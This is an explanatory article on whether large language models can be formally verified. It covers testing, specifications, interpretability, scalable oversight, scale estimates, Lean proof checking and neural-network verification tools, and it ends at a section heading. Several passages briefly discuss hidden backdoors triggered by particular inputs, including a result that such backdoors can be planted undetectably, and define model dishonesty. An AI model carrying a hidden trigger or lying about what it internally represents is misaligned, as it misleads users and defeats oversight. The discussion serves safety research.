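# Can people verify large neural networks, and can interpretability and scalable oversight do the job instead?

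## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another using a large set of adjustable numbers. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks whose inputs and outputs stand for text. Verifying a network means establishing that it has a stated property, such as never giving instructions for making a nerve agent, on every input that matters, not just on the ones people have tried. Nobody can yet verify a property like that for a large language model. Researchers have put much of their effort into two substitutes, interpretability and scalable oversight. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network, and scalable oversight is the use of AI systems to help people judge what other AI systems produce.

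### How a language model works

Here is a network small enough to work by hand. It controls a heater. The input, x, is how many degrees the room is below the temperature its owner chose, from 0 to 10. The output is the heater's power in kilowatts:

power = 0.5 × max(0, 2x − 6)

The numbers 2, −6 and 0.5 are the network's **parameters**, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs and stay the same from one input to the next. If the room is 5 degrees too cold, the network doubles 5 and subtracts 6, which makes 4. The max keeps the 4 because it is above zero, and the network halves it to get 2 kilowatts. If the room is 1 degree too cold, the same calculation gives −4, the max replaces it with 0, and the heater stays off. The value in the middle (4 in the first case, 0 in the second) is an **activation**, a number the network computes internally from a particular input.

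Bigger networks repeat this step many times. A neuron is a unit that multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the results and applies a function like the max. Neurons side by side make a layer, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input. In an image network, early layers might detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper ones combine these into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers. Engineers do not assign these functions to the layers.

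To process text, software first cuts it into chunks called **tokens**. OpenAI estimates that each is roughly three-quarters of an English word. The network's last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a next token, adds it to the text and runs the whole network again. A thousand-word answer takes about 1,300 runs.

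The parameters come from **training**. Suppose the heater gives 2 kilowatts at 5 degrees, but its owner wanted 3. A training algorithm calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the error. Raising 0.5 to 0.6, for instance, gives 2.4 kilowatts. Language models get their parameters the same way. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, developers start with random values and have the model predict the next word of a snippet of text. After each of trillions of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely.

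That stage is pre-training, and it produces a model that continues text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on feedback, rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's check, such as correct solutions to maths problems. No one writes the behaviour in at any point. Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood Research, quoted in *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), compares the process to growing something rather than designing it.

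Researchers can read every parameter of a model they have built and record every activation. But, as Quanta Magazine points out, these numbers are still not an explanation, and they don't let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

### Testing, verification and auditing

Suppose the house's wiring can take 8 kilowatts, so the heater must never draw more. A tester tries 2, 5 and 8 degrees and gets 0, 2 and 5 kilowatts, all within the limit. Verification covers the whole range of inputs at once. If x lies between 0 and 10, then 2x − 6 lies between −6 and 14. Taking the max with 0 gives a value between 0 and 14, and halving that gives a value between 0 and 7. So the heater draws at most 7 kilowatts for every x between 0 and 10.

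The training step that raised the parameter from 0.5 to 0.6 brought the network closer to what its owner wanted at 5 degrees, but it broke the safety property at 10 degrees. There the heater now draws 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 kilowatts, which is over the limit. All three of the tester's inputs still pass. The earlier proof no longer applies, because a proof holds only for the parameters it was about.

*Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), gives a pair of slightly larger networks, each with two inputs, three neurons in the middle and one output. In one of them, every weight (a parameter that multiplies an input) is 1, 0 or −1, and a reader can work out by hand that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights like 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and what it computes is much less clear. Given 3 and 2, it outputs 3.049. Given 4 and 9, it outputs 9.026, and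 given 4 and 93, 92.79. These three tests suggest that this network, which has thirteen parameters, also returns the larger input, with a small rounding error. That is wrong, because when the inputs are −5 and −3, all three middle neurons output 0 and the final output is 0.07, although the larger input is −3.

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs," and describe the difference between testing and verification in terms of bounds. A tester who finds n inputs that cause failure knows that at least n exist. Security requires confidence that *at most* n exist, which more testing of the same kind doesn't provide.

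In symbols, for a network f, a set X of inputs and a property ψ of outputs, the thing to establish is

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)).

Verification software usually searches for a counterexample, an x in X whose output violates ψ (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). If it can show that none exists, the property holds.

Auditing is a different activity again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, to give assurance that what the organisation has stated is accurate or that it meets some standard. The paper also uses "verification" to mean confirming any specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used for training. An auditor can verify in this sense that a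 company ran all the safety tests it said it ran, but the model might still fail on the next input.

### What a person could check

People can check a language model by examining its outputs, its parameters, its training data or the process the company used to develop it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies the kinds of access these checks require. A **black-box** check uses only inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. A **white-box** check also uses parameters or activations, though the paper calls it "grey-box" when the checker gets only some of the internals. Training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results are "outside the box".

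Verification naturally starts with a network's outputs, because they are what affect the world. One bad output shows that the model can produce it, but even a thousand good ones don't rule out a bad one on an untested input. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues note that black-box methods are unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

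A model's parameters determine what it will do with any input, apart from the randomness in picking each token, so they would be enough to verify the model if anyone could understand them. Even without understanding them, a checker can use them to calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure, or can train the model a little further to see whether a dormant dangerous ability emerges.

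Training data shows what a model had the chance to learn, but not what it actually learned. A reader might find recipes for weapons in it, answers to an exam the model later passed, or examples that an attacker planted. The heater's single training example was 3 kilowatts at 5 degrees. The parameters 2, −4 and 0.5 fit that example perfectly and give a heater that peaks at exactly 8 kilowatts, but 2, −6 and 0.75 also fit it perfectly and give one that reaches 10.5. Somebody who had read all of the training data could not tell which set of parameters the heater on the wall was using.

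Evidence can also come from the development process, including who tested the model, what they found, and whether anyone pressured them to finish early. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should look at the whole company and not only its models, partly because harm can come from weak security or from a model that the company uses internally and never releases. Evidence about the process mostly helps people judge how far to trust the other kinds of evidence. It won't reveal a fault that nobody at the company knows about, and outsiders see little of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed and evaluated as limited.

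### Why verification needs a specification

The proof about the heater worked because "at most 8 kilowatts" is exact. Two people with a calculator will always agree on whether an output meets it. A **specification** is an exact statement of the property a system is supposed to have, and without one there is nothing to prove. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) sets out the usual form, in which every input from one set must produce an output in another. Quite a few useful properties can be stated exactly. Bollig mentions that an image classifier's answer should stay the same under small changes to the picture, and that a loan decision should stay the same when only the applicant's gender changes.

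Many others don't. To specify that a classifier labels dogs correctly, someone would have to define mathematically which grids of pixels show a dog. Bollig observes that anyone who could do that probably wouldn't need the network.

Honesty is even harder to specify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes dishonesty as a system asserting things contrary to what it internally "believes". A specification for honesty would cover every input, as with the heater, and require that if the model asserts a statement, it believes that statement. The Consensus puts "believes" in quotation marks, and to check the specification, someone would have to state which activations count as believing which statement. Interpretability methods can suggest an answer in some cases, but nobody has a general one. An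 exact substitute is easy to write, for instance that the model never outputs any sentence from a certain list of falsehoods, but a model could satisfy that and lie about everything else.

So a system can provably meet its specification and still not do what people wanted. A heater that never switches on obeys the 8-kilowatt limit, but the pipes freeze. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) points out that proving any software program meets its specification doesn't establish that the specification captures what its author meant. Checking that is a separate task, which engineers call validation.

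AI companies publish prose documents, which they call specifications or constitutions, describing how their models should behave. Developers can train models towards them and people can judge outputs against them, but a proof can't start from prose. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that written principles only shift the problem of alignment (getting a system to behave as people intend) into the specification. That seems right, but the shift has some value because people can read a specification and argue about it.

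### Judging an output and predicting the next one

**Interpretability** is research that explains a network's behaviour from its parameters and activations. Researchers look for patterns of activations that represent recognisable concepts, then alter those patterns to see how the output changes. VandeHei and Allen report that every leading AI company now has a team trying to work out what its models are doing.

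**Scalable oversight** covers methods that let supervisors judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves, for example by having a second copy of a model argue against the first. Ansh describes the aim as making the overseer stronger than the system it oversees (*scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*). According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading company using these methods in production.

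Interpretability and scalable oversight mostly address different problems, though people often discuss them as rival approaches to the same one. Suppose a model writes 2,000 lines of code for a hospital. Everything that determines whether the code is safe is in those lines, but a reviewer may lack the skill or time to see it. Predicting whether the model will write safe code next month, for a customer nobody has thought of and whose request happens to contain a trigger phrase, is a different problem. Even a highly skilled reviewer can't check that code, because it doesn't exist yet.

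Scalable oversight is for judging the code on the screen. It can also improve the model itself, because developers can reward what a well-equipped judge approves of, and a model trained on better feedback will probably behave better on new inputs too. But this isn't guaranteed. The heater also improved on the input its owner cared about, then went over the limit on another.

Interpretability might help people predict the code a model will write next month. A backdoor has to be somewhere in the parameters before anyone triggers it, so a person who could read them might find it in time. But activations exist only for inputs that somebody has run, so a checker who relies on them still has to guess, to some extent, which inputs to try. Interpretability can also help people judge an answer, if the activations suggest that the model represents that answer as false.

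Predicting a model's behaviour matters more when a single mistake can do more harm. People can catch a chatbot's bad summary, correct it and retrain the model, so judging its output well after the fact may be enough. But if a model can send commands to a power station, somebody has to be able to stop a bad command before it takes effect, or know beforehand that the model won't send one.

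## Could people check every parameter or every training example?

A model's parameters and training data are finite, so in principle people could read every parameter or every training example. For the largest models, that would take hundreds of thousands of years of work. A rich government could pay for this but still wouldn't find out whether the model was safe, because a parameter or a training example usually isn't right or wrong by itself.

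### How large the models are

The best public figures come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight system, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). A year earlier the company's biggest model had 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2* technical report, 2025).

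DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, lists 1.6 trillion parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion parameters, on 27 trillion tokens, according to akmaier's *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table*. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 400 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens for a smaller American model. Even very small models now train on trillions of tokens. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 8.6 billion parameters trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens.

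Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly don't publish these numbers for their leading models. Moonshot admits K3 is weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders can only guess whether those models are also bigger.

Companies are more secretive about data than about parameters. Moonshot did not disclose how many tokens it trained K3 on, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技). NVIDIA's documentation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists the method of collecting the training data as "undisclosed". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some developers, such as a Swiss public consortium, have released a model's data along with its parameters. But for most large models, outsiders can't read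 every training example because they don't have access to the data.

### What the reading would cost

A person who spent one second on each parameter and worked 2,000 hours a year would check 7.2 million parameters a year. At that rate, checking one trillion parameters would take about 139,000 work-years.

For the data, suppose people read 250 words a minute. At three-quarters of a word per token, ten trillion tokens are 7.5 trillion words. Reading them would take 500 million hours, or 250,000 work-years. (The conversion from tokens to words is for English, and is rougher for computer code and other languages.)

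| Model | Parameters | Work-years to read the parameters | Training tokens | Work-years to read the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 389,000 | undisclosed | unknown |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 222,000 | over 32 trillion | over 800,000 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 142,000 | 27 trillion | 675,000 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 56,000 | 17 trillion | 425,000 |
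| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion | 1,200 | 10.5 trillion | 263,000 |

A workforce of 100,000 would take 1.4 years to check one trillion parameters and 2.5 years to check ten trillion tokens. At $20 an hour per person, checking the parameters would cost $5.6 billion and checking the tokens $10 billion. DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens would take the same workforce eight years and cost $32 billion. These estimates assume that only one person looks at each item, and only once.

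Training a model costs much less than having people read its parameters. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, those roughly 5.8 million GPU-hours cost about $23 million. Reading the model's one trillion parameters once would cost about 240 times as much. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* reports a run of just over 30 days on 2,048 GPUs, which would cost about $6 million at the same price. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train a Korean model with 688 billion parameters for about 70 days on 512 GPUs, which would cost about $3.4 million.

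These estimates leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, and the leading closed models probably cost far more to train. But even if a run cost about $1.2 billion, 50 times as much as Mistral's, reading a trillion parameters would cost nearly five times that amount.

The readers would also fall behind because developers keep training their models. Mistral previewed Large 4 on October 6, 2026, then trained it for three more weeks before releasing the parameters, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). In three 40-hour weeks, 100,000 people would have read 43 billion parameters, about 4% of the total, and the extra training could have changed any of them. About three months after K3, Moonshot followed it with K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version described in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*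 (Franzen, 2026).

Still, labour is the smaller obstacle, because programs could do the reading. K3's parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, by Tencent Technology's calculation, and a program reading a hard drive at 200 megabytes a second would get through them in under eight hours. Reading the training data by machine is also fairly cheap. Kimi's launch page (2026) lists a price of $3 per million tokens of new input to K3, so ten trillion tokens would cost $30 million. However, K3 would have to process them in at least ten million separate batches, and somebody would have to decide whether to trust its judgment. The larger obstacle is that nobody can state what a dangerous parameter looks like, and hiring 100,000 people wouldn't change that. With such a description, a program could find every dangerous parameter overnight.

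### Why a parameter can't be right or wrong by itself

Here is the heater network again, next to a second one. As before, x is how many degrees the room is below its chosen temperature, from 0 to 10, and the wiring can take up to 8 kilowatts.

Heater A: power = 0.5 × max(0, 2x − 6)

Heater B: power = 1 × max(0, x − 3)

The two heaters have no parameter in common, yet they draw the same power for every x. Both draw 2 kilowatts at 5 degrees and 7 at 10 degrees. So the number in front of x can correctly be either 2 or 1, depending on the other parameters. The 1 at the front of Heater B is safe there, but if it replaced the 0.5 in Heater A, Heater A would draw 14 kilowatts at 10 degrees, far over the limit.

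In any network whose neurons use the max function, you can double all the parameters going into a neuron and halve the ones going out without changing the network's outputs. You can also swap two neurons in the same layer, along with their parameters. A layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million possible orders, all equivalent. So even a checker who had a perfectly safe network as a reference couldn't judge another network by comparing their parameters one by one, because the other might be equally safe and have very different parameters.

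A bad parameter can also have no effect most of the time. Suppose Heater A gets a second neuron for very cold rooms:

power = 0.5 × max(0, 2x − 6) + w × max(0, x − 9)

If w is 0.5, the heater peaks at 7.5 kilowatts, which is fine. If someone changes w to 3, the heater draws 10 kilowatts at 10 degrees. The change makes no difference below 9 degrees, so tests at 2, 5 and 8 degrees would all pass. A 3 also doesn't look suspicious in a network that already contains a 2 and a −6.

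With these other parameters, w is safe up to 1, but that limit depends on the rest of the network. If −9 becomes −8, a w of 1 gives 9 kilowatts, and the safe limit for w drops to 0.5. Somebody checking w has to know all the other parameters and the range of temperatures the room can have.

Checking every pair of parameters is easy in a network with six parameters. With n parameters there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a trillion parameters form about 5 × 10²³ pairs. At a second per pair, the workforce of 100,000 would need about 700 billion years, roughly fifty times the age of the universe. Most of those pairs probably matter very little, but the checker can't tell which ones matter from the parameter values alone. A fault might also depend on thousands of parameters together.

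Large models also contain many parameters that affect only some inputs. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a network with many parallel sections called experts. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), only 16 of the 896 experts run for any one token. About 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 4%, are used to produce each token. A checker can't skip the others, because different tokens will use them. A fault in an expert that rarely runs may not show up until an unusual input activates that expert.

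Switching off part of a language model to see what changes can make that part seem unimportant when it isn't. Quanta Magazine describes models with several independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing. Researchers have also switched off part of a model and seen other components take over its function. Even when there is strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers can sometimes change the model's information about it by editing somewhere else.

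Researchers can sometimes tell which concept a single neuron responds to. They learn this by running the network on many inputs, not by reading the neuron's parameters and judging whether they are correct.

### Why reading all the data wouldn't be enough

Training examples have a similar problem. A scam email in the training data may help a model write scams, recognise them, or both, so deleting it might make the model safer or easier to fool. The effect depends on the other examples and on how the developers train the model afterwards.

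Even if all the training examples are correct, a model can learn the wrong rule from them. Suppose a shop trains a customer-service model on 10,000 conversations. In every conversation that ended in a refund, the product was faulty and the customer had a receipt. In all the others, the product worked and the customer had no receipt. The model could learn to give refunds for faulty products, or to give them to anyone with a receipt. Someone who read all 10,000 conversations would find no mistakes, but still wouldn't know whether the model would give a refund to a customer who has a receipt and a working product but has changed her mind.

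A careful reader of 10,000 conversations might notice the coincidence and add examples that separate the two rules. That's much harder with ten trillion tokens. Each of the 100,000 readers would see 75 million words, a hundred-thousandth of the total, and many patterns would be spread too thinly for any one reader to notice. The data would also contain an enormous number of coincidences, most of which the model would never learn.

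Training data alone doesn't determine how a model behaves. LLM-jp-4's developers trained two models on the same schedule of data, about 10.5 trillion tokens each. One was the 8.6-billion-parameter model, and the other was a mixture of experts with 32 billion parameters. The developers used different batch sizes, so the smaller model's parameters were updated 3.5 million times and the larger one's 2 million times. Somebody who had spent 263,000 work-years checking the data couldn't tell from it where the two models would behave differently.

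Some training data doesn't exist before training begins. After pre-training on 15.5 trillion tokens, Kimi K2 went through reinforcement learning. It attempted tasks in real and simulated environments, and training reinforced the attempts that succeeded. A developer can record those attempts but can't read them in advance, because they depend on what the model does.

Reading some of the training data is worthwhile because it can turn up specific problems, such as examples that an attacker planted. But it doesn't establish what the model learned from the rest.

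### Why chips, operating systems and proofs are different

People check and trust other enormous things. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors, the Linux operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and some mathematical proofs run to thousands of pages. Size therefore can't be the main reason neural networks are hard to verify.

The difference is that engineers build a chip from parts that each have a specification. A one-bit adder is a circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry (a 1 brought over from the previous column) and outputs a digit and a new carry. An engineer can check all eight of its possible inputs. Sixty-four of these adders chained together can add two 64-digit binary numbers. The combined circuit has about 7 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, too many to test, but engineers don't need to test them all. If every adder is correct and passes its carry to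 the next, the whole sum is correct, for the same reason that column addition works on paper.

Moonshot's launch page for K3 describes a demonstration in which K3 designed a chip in 48 hours out of 1.46 million standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits with known functions, and verified it with ordinary chip-design software. Nobody had to read all 1.46 million cells, because the software had an exact description of what each kind does. The chip was designed to run a tiny language model. The verification could establish that the chip does the model's arithmetic properly, but not that the model's answers are good, because there is no specification for what each of the model's parameters should do.

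Operating systems are a weaker example, since people keep finding bugs in them. But when something goes wrong, programmers can usually trace it to a particular function and look up what that function was supposed to do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how an argument over a large software change might narrow. A reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value, then that the fault lies in a single call to a library (ready-made code the function uses), then that the installed version of the library doesn't match its documentation. A person can check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the change. At each step, there is a definite standard for whether the code is correct. There is no documentation to settle whether the seven-billionth parameter of a neural network should be 0.013 or 0.014.

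A long proof has the same kind of structure. Mathematicians divide it into lemmas, which are smaller results with exact statements. A referee can check the fortieth lemma while taking the first thirty-nine for granted, and if one turns out to be false, the referee can work out which later results relied on it. Computers can now check many such proofs, because each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.

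Even an engineered system can be unsafe when all its parts meet their specifications, because the specifications can have gaps. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors that let one program work out another's secrets from how long certain operations took. The processors computed the right results, but their specifications didn't require them to prevent timing differences from revealing secrets. Still, once engineers knew about Spectre, they could explain it and change the designs.

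Neural networks do have some designed parts. Moonshot's engineers chose how many experts K3 has, how large they are and how the software spreads tokens evenly among them. They can check that this code works. But they didn't decide that one expert would handle chemistry and another French grammar. Training set the parameters inside each expert, and there is no specification of what each one should do. An engineer replacing an adder knows exactly what the new one has to do, whereas someone replacing a K3 expert would have only the old one's behaviour, including its faults, as a guide.

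Even if the parts have no specifications, people can still write one for the whole network, such as that Heater A never draws more than 8 kilowatts. The proof of that limit used all three parameters together and didn't require deciding whether 2 or −6 was the right number. It took only a few lines because the network has one neuron. For anything much larger, a computer has to produce the proof.

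## Could a computer-checked proof do what people cannot?

Mathematicians already accept proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff rewrote it in 24 days. The result is 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which definitions, statements and proofs are exact enough for a computer to check every step.

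Reading those lines at one a second would take six work-years, but a person only has to read the statement of the theorem and trust the **kernel**, the fairly small program that checks Lean proofs. The agents don't need to be honest or even competent, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. The work revealed many small mistakes in the published articles, and 34 deviations that were more noteworthy and that Axiom had to resolve.

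The same arrangement would be very useful for AI. If someone could state a property of a language model as exactly as a theorem, an AI system that nobody trusts could search for a proof. People wouldn't need to read the model's parameters or the proof.

### What people still have to read and trust

Even the statement of a theorem can be hard to read correctly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0.

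An expert can spot that mistake in two lines of code, but the statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which don't belong to any of the infinite families on the list. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and thinks that Axiom's success in proving the statement is by far the strongest evidence that they are right.

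That kind of evidence would be much weaker for AI safety. If the list of groups contained a mistake, the theorem would probably be false and the proof would fail. But a mistake in a safety property may only make the property weaker, and therefore easier to prove.

People also have to check that the proof is of the right statement. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena counts around 38 whose code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had never said that it did.)

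The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. It was invalid, but the kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the error to a missing check. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after someone reported the bug. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug.

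De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel is consistent. This proof rules out programming mistakes that would let the kernel accept a false theorem. The remaining bugs are most likely in the software that turns the kernel's code into a running program. De Moura adds that the current way of running the extra kernels doesn't scale to the largest proofs. Still, to pass, a false proof would have to exploit a bug in every kernel that someone runs on it, and anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check.

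### How to prove something about a network

Verification software can search for a counterexample, or it can calculate bounds that the output can never cross. Most good programs do both.

Here is a heater network with two neurons. As before, x runs from 0 to 10 degrees and the limit is 8 kilowatts.

power = max(0, 2x − 6) − max(0, 2x − 10)

Engineers call the function max(0, …) a **ReLU**, short for rectified linear unit. The neuron on the left raises the power as the room gets colder. Once the room is more than 5 degrees too cold, the neuron on the right cancels any further increase. When the room is 5 degrees too cold, the heater draws 4 − 0 = 4 kilowatts, and at 10 degrees too cold it draws 14 − 10 = 4. It never draws more than 4, but the verification program has not yet proved this.

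The simplest method is **interval bounds**, the calculation of lowest and highest values that proved the first heater safe:

- The raising neuron is the same as the first heater's, so its output lies between 0 and 14.
- 2x − 10 lies between −10 and 10, so the cancelling neuron's output lies between 0 and 10.
- The power therefore lies between 0 − 10 = −10 and 14 − 0 = 14.

These bounds are correct but too loose to be useful, because 14 is over the limit. The program has combined the raising neuron's highest value, which occurs at 10 degrees, with the cancelling neuron's lowest value, which occurs at 5 degrees or less, but a room can't be at both temperatures at once. In a network with many layers, the bounds get looser from one layer to the next.

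The program can cut the range of inputs into pieces. For x from 0 to 5, 5 to 7, 7 to 9 and 9 to 10, interval bounds give maximum powers of 4, 8, 8 and 6 kilowatts. None is above the 8-kilowatt limit, so the program has proved that the heater stays within it. But a photograph has thousands of input values, and cutting each one's range into even two pieces would produce too many combinations to check.

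A better method is to keep track of how each neuron depends on x. The raising neuron's output is never more than 1.4x, a straight line that goes from 0 at x = 0 to 14 at x = 10. The cancelling neuron's output is never less than 0.7 × (2x − 10), which is negative when the neuron is off and is only 70% of its output when it is on. So the power is at most

1.4x − 0.7 × (2x − 10) = 7.

The x's cancel, so the program has a proof for the whole range without splitting it into pieces. It chose 0.7 by trying different slopes and keeping the one that gave the lowest bound. This method is called **linear bound propagation**.

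If the limit were 6 kilowatts, a bound of 7 wouldn't be enough, so the program would split the problem according to whether the cancelling neuron is on. When it is off, x is at most 5 and the power is at most 4. When it is on, both neurons are on and the power is (2x − 6) − (2x − 10) = 4. Splitting into cases and bounding each one is called **branch and bound**. It always gives an answer eventually for networks like this one, but 300 neurons that can each be on or off have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The method is practical only if the bounds are good enough to rule out nearly all of them in large groups.

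### Why some networks are hard to verify

Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is **NP-hard**. A verification method that was always fast could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle 3-SAT, you have to set switches to satisfy a list of rules, each involving three switches. One rule might be "a is on, or b is on, or c is off". If 1 means on and 0 means off, the neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when the switches break this rule and 0 when they don't. A network that has one such neuron for each rule and adds up their outputs will output the number of broken rules. (A few more neurons can exclude switches that are partway between on and off.) Proving that this network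 never outputs 0 therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-discovered refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow discusses them in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Under the hypothesis, 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The refutations show that it takes less, but that can still be far too long, and network verification remains NP-hard. Nobody knows whether any NP-hard problem has an algorithm that is always fast, which is the P versus NP question.

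NP-hardness is about the worst case, and many real cases are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 networks that contain 3-SAT puzzles with between 2 and 100 switches. Four of the competing programs solved all 100. But nobody trains a network to be easy to verify without a special effort, and an attacker might try to make one hard to verify.

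Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can deliberately hide a backdoor in a network that no efficient test can find. A developer might still be able to prove that a network has no backdoor from what they know about how they made it, but someone who only receives the finished network may not have that option.

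### What verification programs can handle

The annual competition gives each program a network, a property and a time limit, and scores it on how many properties it proves or refutes. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Here are its results on some of them:

| What the network does | Parameters | Property | Problems settled |
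|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence get the same answer | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | Advice follows set rules | 186 of 186 |
| Classifies small pictures, using a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the answer | 123 of 200 |
| Classifies small pictures, using an older design | 3.6 million | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the answer | 177 of 200 |
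| Classifies photographs | 138 million | Pixel changes don't alter the answer | 18 of 18 |

Katz and colleagues worked on these same aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons each. Some of the original problems took days or never finished. In 2026, each program had 116 seconds per problem, and three programs solved all 186 problems.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The hardest networks in the table are the transformers, the type of network that language models use. They have only two or three layers and get about 60% of ordinary test pictures right, but they multiply activations together in ways that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The test's designers also made it harder by removing pictures that a simple method could handle. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But Ladner and colleagues note that wrongly reported proofs might go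 undetected on this test, because its designers had also removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples.

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many. The difference in what has to be proved probably matters even more. Most of the image problems cover a single image and very small changes to it, so a proof for one photograph of a dog doesn't apply to the next. For a language model, people want a proof that covers every prompt anyone might type.

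The sentence classifier is the example closest to a chatbot. One version has to recognise when a person is asking whether they are talking to a robot. But the verified network is tiny, and its input is a list of numbers that a separate, unverified language model produces from each sentence. Of the 1,080 properties, 662 were false, though some of the counterexamples may be lists of numbers that no real sentence would produce.

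Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. The competition included image classifiers from this line of research. One of them gets 85% of its test pictures right, but α,β-CROWN can prove for only 60% of the pictures that the answer stays right when each pixel value changes by up to 2/255. About one in seven proof attempts ran past 1,000 seconds.

The verification programs can also make mistakes, and they are much larger than Lean's kernel. In the main track, eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and the winner gave one. Many of the programs also treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a proof can fail to hold for the network as it runs. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would be closer to how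 Lean works.

### Proofs based on explanations

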